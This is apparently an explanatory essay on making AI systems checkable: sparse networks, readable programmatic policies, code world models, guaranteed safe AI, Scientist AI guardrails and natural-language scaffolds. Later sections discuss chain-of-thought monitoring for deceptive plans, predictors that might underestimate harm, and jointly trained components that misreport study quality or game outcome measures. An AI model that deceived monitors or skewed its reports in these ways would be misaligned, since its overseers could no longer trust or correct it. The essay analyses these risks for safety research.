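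Most of the descriptions concern a single word or its immediate neighbours. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that they also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. Knowing that a weight matters at the word "import", for example, doesn't tell us which prediction it changes or why. But examining single weights can correct a mistaken impression of a neuron. One neuron in the replication's sparse model looked like a detector for verbs of speech such as "whispered", but its individual weights showed that "thought" and "believed" lower its activation and that punctuation affects it too.

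### Thinning out attention in existing models

A cheaper approach starts from a model that somebody has already trained. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, left the neurons densely connected and removed connections between tokens. In ordinary attention, every token receives at least a little information from every earlier one. Draye and colleagues put a gate on each of these connections, which is either open or shut, and trained the model to

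minimise the number of open gates, while keeping the loss ≤ τ

The limit τ is slightly above the original model's loss. Training increases the pressure on the gates to close when the loss is below τ and reduces it when the loss is above τ.

GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, kept 0.22% of its attention connections while its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, which leaves each token in its 512-token texts with only one or two connections in an average attention head. Its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29, and it did about as well as before on a range of benchmarks. Draye and colleagues needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components in the circuits for specific tasks.

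This shows that most attention connections in these models are dispensable, and the method works on models far larger than OpenAI's sparse transformers. The small rise in loss is much easier to accept than a hundredfold increase in computation. People can see more clearly which earlier words a prediction draws on, but they still can't read what the model does with those words, because the neurons that process the information at each position are as densely connected as before.

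## Can readable programs replace neural networks as decision-makers?

Replacing a neural network with a program that people can read is a more direct option than making the network sparse. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its action in each situation. A programmatic policy is written as a program, a list of rules or a decision tree instead of a neural network.

A standard test problem called MountainCar needs only two lines. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right. The policy receives the car's position and velocity and has to get it to the top in as few steps as possible:

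```
if velocity > 0: push right
otherwise:       push left
```

The car always pushes in the direction it is already moving, so it climbs a little higher each time, like someone on a swing. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that this rule took about 120 steps on average in tests. Anyone can memorise the rule, predict the car's next action, and see that the car's position doesn't affect that action.

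For most problems, nobody knows a good rule in advance. The first successful methods got one by copying a neural network.

### Copying a trained network

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a neural policy into a decision tree. Training a tree on recordings of the network's play works badly, because the tree makes mistakes and ends up in situations the network never reached. VIPER therefore runs the current tree, records the situations it gets into, checks what the network would do in each, and trains a new tree on everything collected so far. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

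An older algorithm, DAGGER, already worked this way. VIPER also concentrates on situations where a mistake is costly, by giving each situation s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − the smallest Q(s, a) over all actions a

V(s) is the total future reward if the network plays on from s, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and then plays on. Suppose the ball in the video game Pong is far away, and the three possible paddle movements lead to totals of 10, 10 and 9.9. The weight is then 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the totals might be 10, 9 and 8. The weight is then 10 − 8 = 2, so this situation counts 20 times as much in training.

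| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly.

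Trees are also easier to verify than networks. For toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues wrote the ball's motion and the tree's choices as a set of linear inequalities, then used a solver to search for starting positions from which the paddle would miss the ball. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found such a position near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The researchers examined the case by hand and added one node to the tree, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

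Their other proofs covered less. They proved that the cart's pole stays up for the first ten time steps, using a simplified version of the physics. They also wanted to prove that the pole settles upright, but neither the tree nor the network had this property, even though both had perfect scores, so they had to copy a controller from classical control theory. They had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could only calculate how far a situation can change before the tree chooses a different action. This took about three seconds per situation, while the same check on a neural policy took between 12 seconds and more than an hour.

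Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, copied a network into source code. They wrote a template that allows only programs that switch between simple feedback controllers, and then searched it for the program whose actions were closest to the network's. They tested this on a car-racing simulator with 29 sensors. One of the programs controls acceleration and, in plainer notation, looks like this:

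```
target = 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, otherwise 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 × (target − speed)
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − speed)
             + 48.79 × (previous speed − speed)
```

Here "speed" is the engine's speed on a scale from 0 to 1. At a steady 0.42, the acceleration is about +0.08 on the centre line and −0.08 elsewhere. A reader can also see that the program ignores 27 of the 29 sensors, so a bend ahead can't affect the acceleration until it changes the car's position or engine speed.

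The programs were slower than the network, taking 62 seconds per lap on an easy track versus the network's 54, and 159 seconds on a harder one versus 110. Without a network to copy, the search found a program that took 127 seconds on the easy track but none that could finish the harder one. Verma and colleagues proved that the acceleration can't change abruptly while the engine speed is nearly steady. They also proved limits on how large the acceleration can be, but concede that these are of little use because the simulator already enforces tighter limits.

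### Do programs cope better with new situations?

When Verma and colleagues tried both policies on four new tracks, the programs finished every race and the network crashed on every track. LEAPS, a system that searches for programs without a neural policy to copy, produced similar results. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) introduced it for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. LEAPS first trains a network to represent programs as lists of numbers, so that programs that behave similarly have similar lists. It then searches for a list that translates back into a high-scoring program. It learned on grids of at most 12 × 12 cells, and its programs for two of five tasks also worked perfectly on 100 × 100 grids, where neural policies mostly failed.

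Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, reexamined these comparisons. The group includes Levi Lelis, who has worked on programmatic policies for years. They suspected that the racing programs coped with new tracks because they drove slowly. The reward during training had been

β × speed along the track − sideways speed − speed × distance from the centre line

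with β = 1. They trained new networks with β = 0.5, which makes speed less valuable. Most of the networks that learned to finish the easy training track also finished its two test tracks (76% and 69%), and all those that learned the harder one finished both of its test tracks. They were also faster than the program on the harder training track and its two test tracks. Training was unreliable, though, as only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish the easy track and only 4 of 15 the harder one.

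In the Karel experiments, some of the networks received the whole grid as input, while the programs could only check the cells around the robot. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same narrow view, plus its own last action, and it got perfect scores on four of the five tasks on the large grid. With so little information, a policy can learn to follow the wall, which works in a maze of any size. In a third comparison, where the task was to leave a tight parking space, two of 30 programs and none of 15 networks solved every test case, but the average success rate was 16% for the programs and 18% for the networks.

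Much of the programs' advantage therefore came from narrow inputs and cautious driving, and people can give a network both. Rajabpour and colleagues still think programs have an advantage on problems that need an organised memory. They built a maze with few walls to follow, in which a network succeeded about 10% of the time even at the size it had trained on. A language model wrote a standard algorithm, breadth-first search, which solves the maze at any size. The comparison is weak because breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant cells. The algorithm was also almost certainly in the language model's training data, whereas the network was trained from scratch.

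### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it much easier to produce programmatic policies, because they can already write many algorithms. In Code as Policies (2022), a model wrote Python code for robots from a few examples. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the code processed the output of a perception system and set the parameters of ready-made movements. Voyager (2023) played the video game Minecraft and saved working code for each new skill in a library. More recent systems repeatedly run a program, give the results to the model, and have it revise the code.

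*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini-2.5-Flash, a fairly small model, to write a Python policy for each of 16 one-player text games. The finished programs don't call a language model. They scored 0.870 on average, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.844 when it chose every move with extended reasoning. The programs cost almost nothing to run, compared with about $640 for the GPT-5.2 tests. But they scored higher than GPT-5.2 in only three games, lower in five and the same in eight, so their higher average depends on large margins in a few games.

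In October 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues reported a harder test in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*. Programs written by language models played against 1,920 archived programs by human contestants in 12 strategy games from a programming competition at Tsinghua University. Claude Opus 5.5's programs came first in six games. No model's program came first in the other six, which mostly have longer rules. This is good evidence that language models can compete with human programmers, but the opponents weren't neural policies.

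Direct comparisons with neural policies are fewer and smaller. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that its programs matched a standard neural method on two control tasks. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive results in games with several players.

Robots with several joints are harder to control with readable programs. In *EliteTable*, Farmer (2026) had a language model write and revise programs for six control tasks. The best programs typically scored 214 at landing a spacecraft, against a target of 200, but about −8 at making a two-legged robot walk, against a target of 300. Farmer used a modest model and short searches, so others may do better. But VIPER also needed by far its largest tree for a running robot, which suggests that people may not be able to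 write this kind of movement as a short list of rules.

### Readable code with an opaque origin

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a similar loop to search for many kinds of algorithms. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, code that scores any candidate program. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database, language models propose changes to them, and the evaluator scores the results. The best programs go back into the database for the next round. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

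The result is ordinary code, but nobody can say how the language model came up with it. That hardly matters for some problems. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a rival system, criticizes AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery, a faster way to multiply matrices, as a set of coefficients whose optimality nobody can explain, but anyone can multiply out the formulas and confirm that they give the right product.

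A policy for a robot or a vehicle rarely has such a complete test, and the evaluator may reward the wrong thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months adjusting their instructions and scoring before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. People who can't rely on the evaluator have to read the code, and the names that the language model chose in it can be misleading. In one of the game programs that Yang and colleagues studied, a variable called `seriousThreat` is true if enemies are threatening the base or have recently damaged it. A reader can check whether that name fits because the code defines the variable, whereas a neural unit labelled "fur" has no such definition.

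### When the program is too long

VIPER's tree for the running robot has nearly 10,000 nodes, so it isn't simulatable in Lipton's sense. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about deep VIPER trees in general. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires.

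Software can check a decision tree that is too large for a person to understand. Bastani and colleagues ran their Pong check even on the tree with 7,967 nodes, and it took about 40 seconds per situation. People can therefore know particular facts about a program for certain even when it is too long to follow. But they have to think of each property before they can check it, and a proof that the paddle never misses won't reveal other problems.

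Short programs can be hard to understand too. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives a one-line rule that tells a scheduler to put the job with the most work remaining first whenever

1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0

AO measures how many operations are available, and ST measures how much their durations vary. A person can compute the sum in a minute, but explaining why the five quantities should have these weights is much harder. A quantity's weight can also depend on which others are in the formula, as the weight of vaccination does in Lipton's flu model.

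### When the program calls a network

Suppose a robot runs this program:

```
if distance(detect("person")) < 1.5: stop
otherwise: continue
```

It is as short as the MountainCar rule, but `detect` is probably a neural network. Even if someone proved that the robot stops whenever `detect` finds a person within 1.5 metres, the robot could still run into a person `detect` misses. VIPER's Atari Pong tree has the same gap. A separate step extracts the tree's seven input numbers, such as the ball's position, from the screen, and the calculations about the tree don't cover mistakes in that step.

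The program is still more transparent than a network that goes straight from camera to motors, because people know what it does with the detector's output and can test the detector separately. Removing the detector isn't easy, though. In one of Farmer's tasks, programs had to steer a car using only raw pixel colours, and none of the ten searches reached the target score.

Programs may also be short because they call functions in which people have already handled the difficult parts. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models that write robot programs and found that they succeeded less often when they had fewer human-designed functions to call. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) gives the network an even larger role. Coding agents write and improve the robot's tools, but a large model chooses which tool to run while the robot is working and reconsiders after each one. People can therefore read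 every tool and still be unable to predict which one the robot will use next.

### When the code keeps changing

Yang and colleagues recorded how one model, GLM-5.3, revised its program for a game in which heroes mine gold and attack the enemy's base. Over 16 full evaluations, the program rose from 41st place to 2nd. The model raised the penalty for sending two heroes to the same mine from 600 to 2,000 and then to 5,000. It also tried giving the team four heroes, but the program dropped to 46th and the model went back to its best version.

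Each revision changes a few visible lines, which is much easier to follow than an update to every parameter of a network. But the program was more than 470 lines long, and someone who understands one version may not understand the next. Any proof also has to be repeated after each revision. Bastani and colleagues reran their solver after each repair to the toy Pong controller. Each run took five seconds, so such checks could keep up with revisions even when people can't read them fast enough.

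A language model with fixed parameters rewrites the game program between matches, so people can read the current policy but can't work out from its code what the next one will be. An agent that also rewrote the code governing its own revisions would be even harder to predict, because people would have to work out how each change affects later ones. Lou and colleagues hope to make the whole system improve itself by training the language model on the programs it has written, which would turn readable policies back into parameters.

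### Can people predict or repair these programs?

Researchers usually assume that programmatic policies are readable and seldom test whether people can understand them. Verma and colleagues wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that tests with people are rare because participants have to understand both programming and the task.

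*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) tested whether people could predict how a neural network would steer a simulated car. Participants were shown what the car saw, along with short logical rules extracted from the network, and asked which of two steering angles would come next. Those who found the rules helpful tended to guess correctly. The researchers call this a minimal study, and the rules described a network that still controlled the car.

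The LEAPS paper instead asked people without expert knowledge to fix flawed Karel programs, and their small edits made the robot perform much better. This is more direct evidence that the programs are readable, because someone who didn't understand a program would be unlikely to improve it. But Karel's language has only five actions and a few simple conditions.

A third approach uses no participants. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) copied neural policies into small programs and estimated how easily people could simulate them. The estimates led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, and no type of policy offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task. The policies people would now be most likely to have to check are programs of several hundred lines that a language model has written and revised,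 but none of these studies asked people to find a fault in one.

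## Can an explicit world model make an AI system checkable?

A rule like the one for MountainCar turns a situation directly into an action. Other systems first predict what each possible action would lead to, using a part called a world model. Engineers can keep the world model separate from the goal and from the procedure that chooses actions, hoping that people can then inspect each part on its own.

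Take a robot that delivers medicines along a hospital corridor. Its world model f predicts the next state of the corridor from the current state s and an action a. A cost C measures how bad a state is, and a planner chooses

the action a with the lowest C(f(s, a))

If the robot hits a trolley, engineers can check whether f failed to predict the trolley's movement, whether C penalized collisions too little, or whether the planner missed a better action. In an end-to-end policy, prediction, penalties and planning are mixed in the same parameters.

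### Separate but unreadable

A world model can be a separate part of an AI system without being readable. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. One network turns the board into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second predicts the reward and the next hidden state for each possible move, and a third estimates which moves are promising and how the game will end. A tree search uses these predictions to choose a move. Training penalises errors in the predicted rewards, results and moves, but it doesn't require a hidden state to correspond to a board position, so someone who reads the hidden state five imagined moves ahead may be unable to tell where the pieces are.

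Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer systems also represent their predictions as learned numbers, but training requires those numbers to contain enough information to reconstruct the image. People can therefore turn a prediction back into video. This is an improvement, but a video shows only one prediction, not the rule that produced it.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a more thorough division in 2022. His architecture has modules for perception, prediction, cost, action and short-term memory, and a configurator that sets up the others for the task at hand. Engineers would hard-wire part of the cost module, so some of the system's goals would be explicit. LeCun didn't mean the world model to be readable, though. One network turns an observation x into a representation s(x), another turns a later observation y into s(y), and training reduces

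distance between s(y) and predictor(s(x), z)

where z stands for whatever x leaves undetermined about the outcome. Predicting a representation instead of an image lets the system ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. But training chooses which details to keep, and there is no video to watch unless somebody adds a decoder. An engineer who wants the cost module to penalise injuries also has to find out how the learned representation encodes an injury.

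### World models written as code

A language model can write the world model as a program instead. WorldCoder (2024) explores an environment, records what happens, and has a language model write Python functions for how the state changes and what earns a reward. Once the code works, planning needs no further calls to the language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes WorldCoder, which uses a language model to build a simulation, from systems that use the language model itself as the simulation. In tests on grid worlds and simple planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than neural methods. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), it could also adapt to a new environment by editing its code.

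WorldCoder's program must fit the recorded experience and also be optimistic, meaning it must imply that the agent can reach a reward. This encourages exploration, but it also means that some lines of the code may be optimistic guesses, and a reader can't tell which ones without comparing the program with the records.

Games are the best-tested case for explicit world models. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions that a game's world model needs when it is written as code, including one that returns the state after a move, one that lists the legal moves, and one that gives the payoffs at the end. For card games, another function samples complete histories that fit what a player has seen, because the planner has to guess the hidden cards. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind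 had a language model write this code from a description of the rules and some recorded play. An ordinary search algorithm then used the code to choose moves. In nine of ten games, this method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly.

The advantage can be large even in a simple game. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that a search using a program written by a language model beat the same language model 29–1 at Connect Four. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total. The program had a transition accuracy of 1.0, meaning it predicted every test move correctly. According to the paper, however, a program can predict accurately without being good enough to play with.

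An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a program gets a rule wrong that matters on one move in 2,000, and somebody tests it on 500 recorded moves. The probability that the test misses the error is

(1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

If the error in the world model makes a harmless pattern of pieces count as a win, random players will rarely produce that pattern. A planner searches for wins, so it will steer towards the pattern whenever it can. The model's accuracy on recorded moves is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the moves a planner will choose, and a better planner finds more of the errors.

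In a game, people can compare the program with the official rules, and losing a match does no harm. Most of the world has no such rules. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo* (2024) demonstrated the approach in a range of small environments and left more complex ones to future language models and better ways of generating code.

### A proof that depends on a model

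A world model is also useful for checking an AI that somebody else built. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching a quantitative safety guarantee to an AI system. The guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model. They ranked methods of building each part by how much safety the method would provide.

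| Part | For the hospital robot | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | How people and the robot move | A trained black-box simulator | A model proven consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | At most a 2% risk of hitting someone in 1,000 crossings | Human judges' intuitions | A complete account of what people want |
| Verifier | A calculation of the risk | Informal tests | A proof short enough for people to check |

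MuZero's world model would be near the bottom of this scale. A probabilistic program written by a language model would be higher, depending on how thoroughly experts audited it.

People have to understand the world model and the specification, but the robot's controller can be an unreadable neural network. They don't have to understand the proof either, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it. The approach therefore needs far less transparency than a fully readable system would.

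Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't give strong enough guarantees, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Suppose the world model assumes that somebody steps in front of the robot on 1 crossing in 100, and that the robot fails to stop in time on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions. The risk on one crossing is

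0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

and the risk over 1,000 crossings is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

This is below the limit of 2%, so the verifier approves the robot. But suppose the floor is wet on a tenth of the crossings, and the robot fails to stop 5% of the time on a wet floor. The average failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, and the real risk over 1,000 crossings is about 5.7%. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that the hospital's floors are always dry.

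### How wrong can the model be?

Dalrymple and colleagues expect models to be wrong sometimes, and they give a simple bound. Suppose somebody proves that the robot never hits anyone in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps. The robot then meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With 1,000 crossings and ε = 0.001, the guarantee is only 37%. For a guarantee of 98%, ε would have to be about 0.00002. The bound is pessimistic, since most errors in the model wouldn't hurt anyone, but somebody still has to find out what ε is. Showing with 95% confidence that it is no more than 0.00002 would take about 150,000 test crossings without an error. Even then, the result would hold only if later crossings resembled the tests, an assumption that a world model was supposed to make unnecessary.

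It is often better to make the model less specific. Suppose it contains the line

```
stopping_distance = speed**2 / 12
```

At 1.5 metres per second, this gives 0.19 metres. A reader can see that the line ignores the state of the floor, which would be very hard to discover in a neural world model. If a wet floor has a third of the grip, the divisor should be 4, and the robot needs 0.56 metres to stop. An engineer can let the divisor take any value from 4 to 12 and require a proof for all of them. The proof then covers wet floors without anyone estimating how often they occur, but the robot has to slow to about 0.87 metres per second to stop within 0.19 metres. The range is also an assumption, because spilled oil could bring the divisor below 4.

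Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, so the world model would instead list things people might do, and the verifier would check them all. This is feasible for the corridor because people's speed is limited, but for a chatbot the list would have to include every way a person might react to a sentence.

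### What critics doubt

The basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for errors in the design of its landing system. Their proofs didn't cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Engineers also use formal methods on parts of self-driving cars, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

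Agustín Martínez Suñé, who later joined a British programme that funds this research, replied that guaranteed safe AI doesn't need a zero failure rate, because the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. This is a fair correction, but the hospital robot's specification was also probabilistic, and the guarantee was still wrong by a factor of nearly six.

A second objection is that nobody can model the most serious threats. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. That seems feasible if "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences. A proof that a machine can't make anything harmful would require a model of how any new sequence affects the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification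 is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals require with a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it. Second, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit. Third, if an AI is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.

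The first two replies are sound, though they don't show that the resulting guarantee would be strong enough to be useful. The third is weaker, because an AI can break into a computer with an accurate model of only one way in, while a verifier has to cover all of them. The AI's model might also be a mass of learned numbers that people can't audit.

Another defence appeals to Gödel's proof that anything that follows logically from a set of axioms can be formally proved from them. This doesn't help if the axioms omit a relevant fact, such as that the floor is wet.

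Manipulation is probably the hardest case. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that defends the approach, suggests using it for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone could model every possible human reaction, or specify that an AI must not exploit people. Until someone can, the approach could still limit such an AI to tasks with formally checkable results, but this rules out much of what people want from AI. Hatfield-Dodds thinks systems limited in this way would be uncompetitive, though he broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software.

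### Many theories instead of one

Instead of relying on one world model, people can use several and weigh them by the evidence. This is part of Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A Scientist AI would generate theories that explain the available data and use them to answer questions. It would be non-agentic: it would predict and explain but not pursue goals. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks an agent's risky actions.

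In its ideal form, the system would calculate

P(harm | action, data) = the sum over all theories of P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose two theories fit the hospital robot's records. One implies that the brakes work equally well on any floor, and the other that they work badly on wet floors. The first has a probability of 0.9 and predicts a 0.1% risk of hitting somebody who steps out on a wet morning. The second has a probability of 0.1 and predicts a 30% risk. The overall risk is

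0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3.1%

A guardrail with a limit of 1% would stop the robot, while one that used only the more likely theory would let it proceed. The method fails if no person or system has proposed the second theory, or if misleading data has made its probability very low.

Calculating the probabilities exactly would take far too long, so a neural network has to approximate them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that a system can translate into natural language and back with little error. People could then read the theories and the probabilities, but the network that produces them might be as opaque as any other.

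The main concern is whether such a network would predict honestly. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the proposal, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) introduced a mathematical safety case for it in July. Ordinary text mixes facts with things people wrote for a purpose, so the argument relies on training data that would distinguish "the drug is safe" from "the manufacturer wrote that the drug is safe". The network would then treat the manufacturer's claim as evidence to explain instead of learning to imitate it. The argument also relies on a training signal that would reward accurate probabilities and never the effects a prediction has once people act on it.

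LawZero's team then proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous despite its guardrails. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way. The team argues that such coordinated underestimation is rare among randomly initialised networks, and that nothing in training directly encourages it.

This is a theorem about training, and its value depends on whether real training satisfies its assumptions. One assumption is that dangerous predictors are rare. That could fail even if the predictor has no hidden goal, because one mistaken concept can affect many answers. For example, a predictor that doesn't represent wet floors would underestimate the risk of every robot, trolley and wheelchair in the hospital. LawZero would presumably reply that a well-trained predictor should be uncertain in unfamiliar situations,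 but that has to be shown for actual networks.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that an honest predictor may not reveal everything it knows, but it won't lie. ("ELK" is the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.) That could be enough for a guardrail, as long as the predictor doesn't withhold that an action is dangerous.

The separation between prediction and action also depends on how people use the system. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world, and they want to increase the first while limiting the other two. But anyone can put a good predictor inside an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal. LawZero's guarantees cover goals that arise within the predictor but don't prevent this use. In an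 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio described an extension meant to turn the predictor into a capable agent while keeping the safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice and think the design may arrive too late to matter.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. He wanted to show that AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work while meeting mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build support for a rule that powerful AI may act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety.

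ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also dropped the next round of funding for applications that control physical systems. In May 2026, Ammann, who was then directing the programme, wrote in a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

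The programme now builds open-source tools that let AI agents write formal models and proofs, and it is applying them first to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Cybersecurity is a much easier setting for a world model, because software follows rules that people wrote. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, including attacks on a helicopter. The shift to cybersecurity makes success more likely, but success would be weaker evidence that anyone can guarantee how a general-purpose AI will behave among people.

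Ammann still hopes to move on to energy grids, transport and medical devices, either before the programme ends in late 2027 or afterwards. She expects that, as AI systems write more of the proofs, people's trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore developing tools that search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare a model's predictions with what happens. In the hospital, such a monitor could detect that the robot took 0.56 metres to stop instead of 0.19, and slow the robot down before anyone stepped out.

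## Does passing information in natural language make a system transparent?

Language models write in language people can read, and several groups have proposed using this to make whole systems readable, even though nobody has a formal world model of everything people discuss with a chatbot. Ordinary software around the models, called a scaffold, splits a task into small pieces and gives each piece to a separate model call. The calls pass each other only text. Each call still runs an unreadable neural network, but if it does only a little work, most of the system's reasoning should appear in the messages.

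### One question in five steps

The research lab Ought was an early advocate of such systems. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them. A scaffold might handle the question like this (the messages are invented):

| Call | Text it receives | Text it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | "Should I take iron?" | "Do iron tablets reduce tiredness in adults with low iron?" |
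| Search | The clarified question | Thirty studies |
| Check, once per study | The question and one study | "Relevant: yes. Randomised trial: yes. Serious flaws: no." |
| Filter | All thirty checks | The four studies that passed |
| Summarise | Those four studies | "Probably a small benefit" |

If no study passes, the scaffold relaxes the question and searches again. Someone who doubts the answer can read the thirty checks and might find that one call accepted a trial on professional athletes. They could not inspect a single model trained end to end in this way.

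Ought called this approach supervising process instead of outcomes. Process supervision judges whether each step is sensible, whatever it leads to, while outcome supervision adjusts a system according to how good its final results are. Ought expected process supervision to help with questions whose outcomes nobody will know for decades, such as the long-term effects of a policy. It also expected the approach to be safer, because a system can't learn to game a measure of final results if its training doesn't use one.

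Ought built Elicit, a research assistant for literature reviews, on this principle, and it became a separate company in 2023. Ought had already identified the main threat to its proposal, which is that developers can almost always raise a score by training all the pieces together towards it, and the pieces then lose their separate meanings. For example, if training rewards the search call whenever users like the final answer, its queries may come to favor studies that users find agreeable. Ought hoped that advanced systems would reject changes that blurred their components' roles, but conceded that this would protect only individual systems, and only if the difference between clear and unclear roles was fairly sharp.

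In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed a less structured version called externalised reasoning oversight. A language model writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) before it answers, and other software scans that text for anything people wouldn't approve of, such as a plan to deceive them. This version has spread furthest, and OpenAI now monitors the chains of thought of its most capable models while they work.

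The AI safety company Conjecture had a broader aim. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building systems whose abilities people can predict and limit, as an easier step than building a superhuman AI with the right goals. Such a system would be good at a task for the same reasons a person is. Conjecture kept most of the technical details private, so outsiders couldn't test the idea. A later web page with the same title describes the more modest aim of automating real workflows with software built from components that use language models sparingly.

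### What the text has to do

These proposals work only if the text carries the reasoning that matters and means the same thing to the models as to human readers.

The iron example could fail in either way. The summarising call may ignore the four studies it receives and rely on what the model learned in training, that iron helps tired people. Engineers could test this by replacing the studies with four that found no benefit. If the call still returns "Probably a small benefit", the studies didn't affect the answer, however reasonable the record looks.

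Suppose instead that developers trained all the calls together to produce answers that users like. The checking call might start to write "Serious flaws: no" about weak studies with results users like. The message would still determine which studies the system used, but a reader would misunderstand it. This is the same problem as leakage in concept bottlenecks, where a unit called "fur" also carries information about the species.

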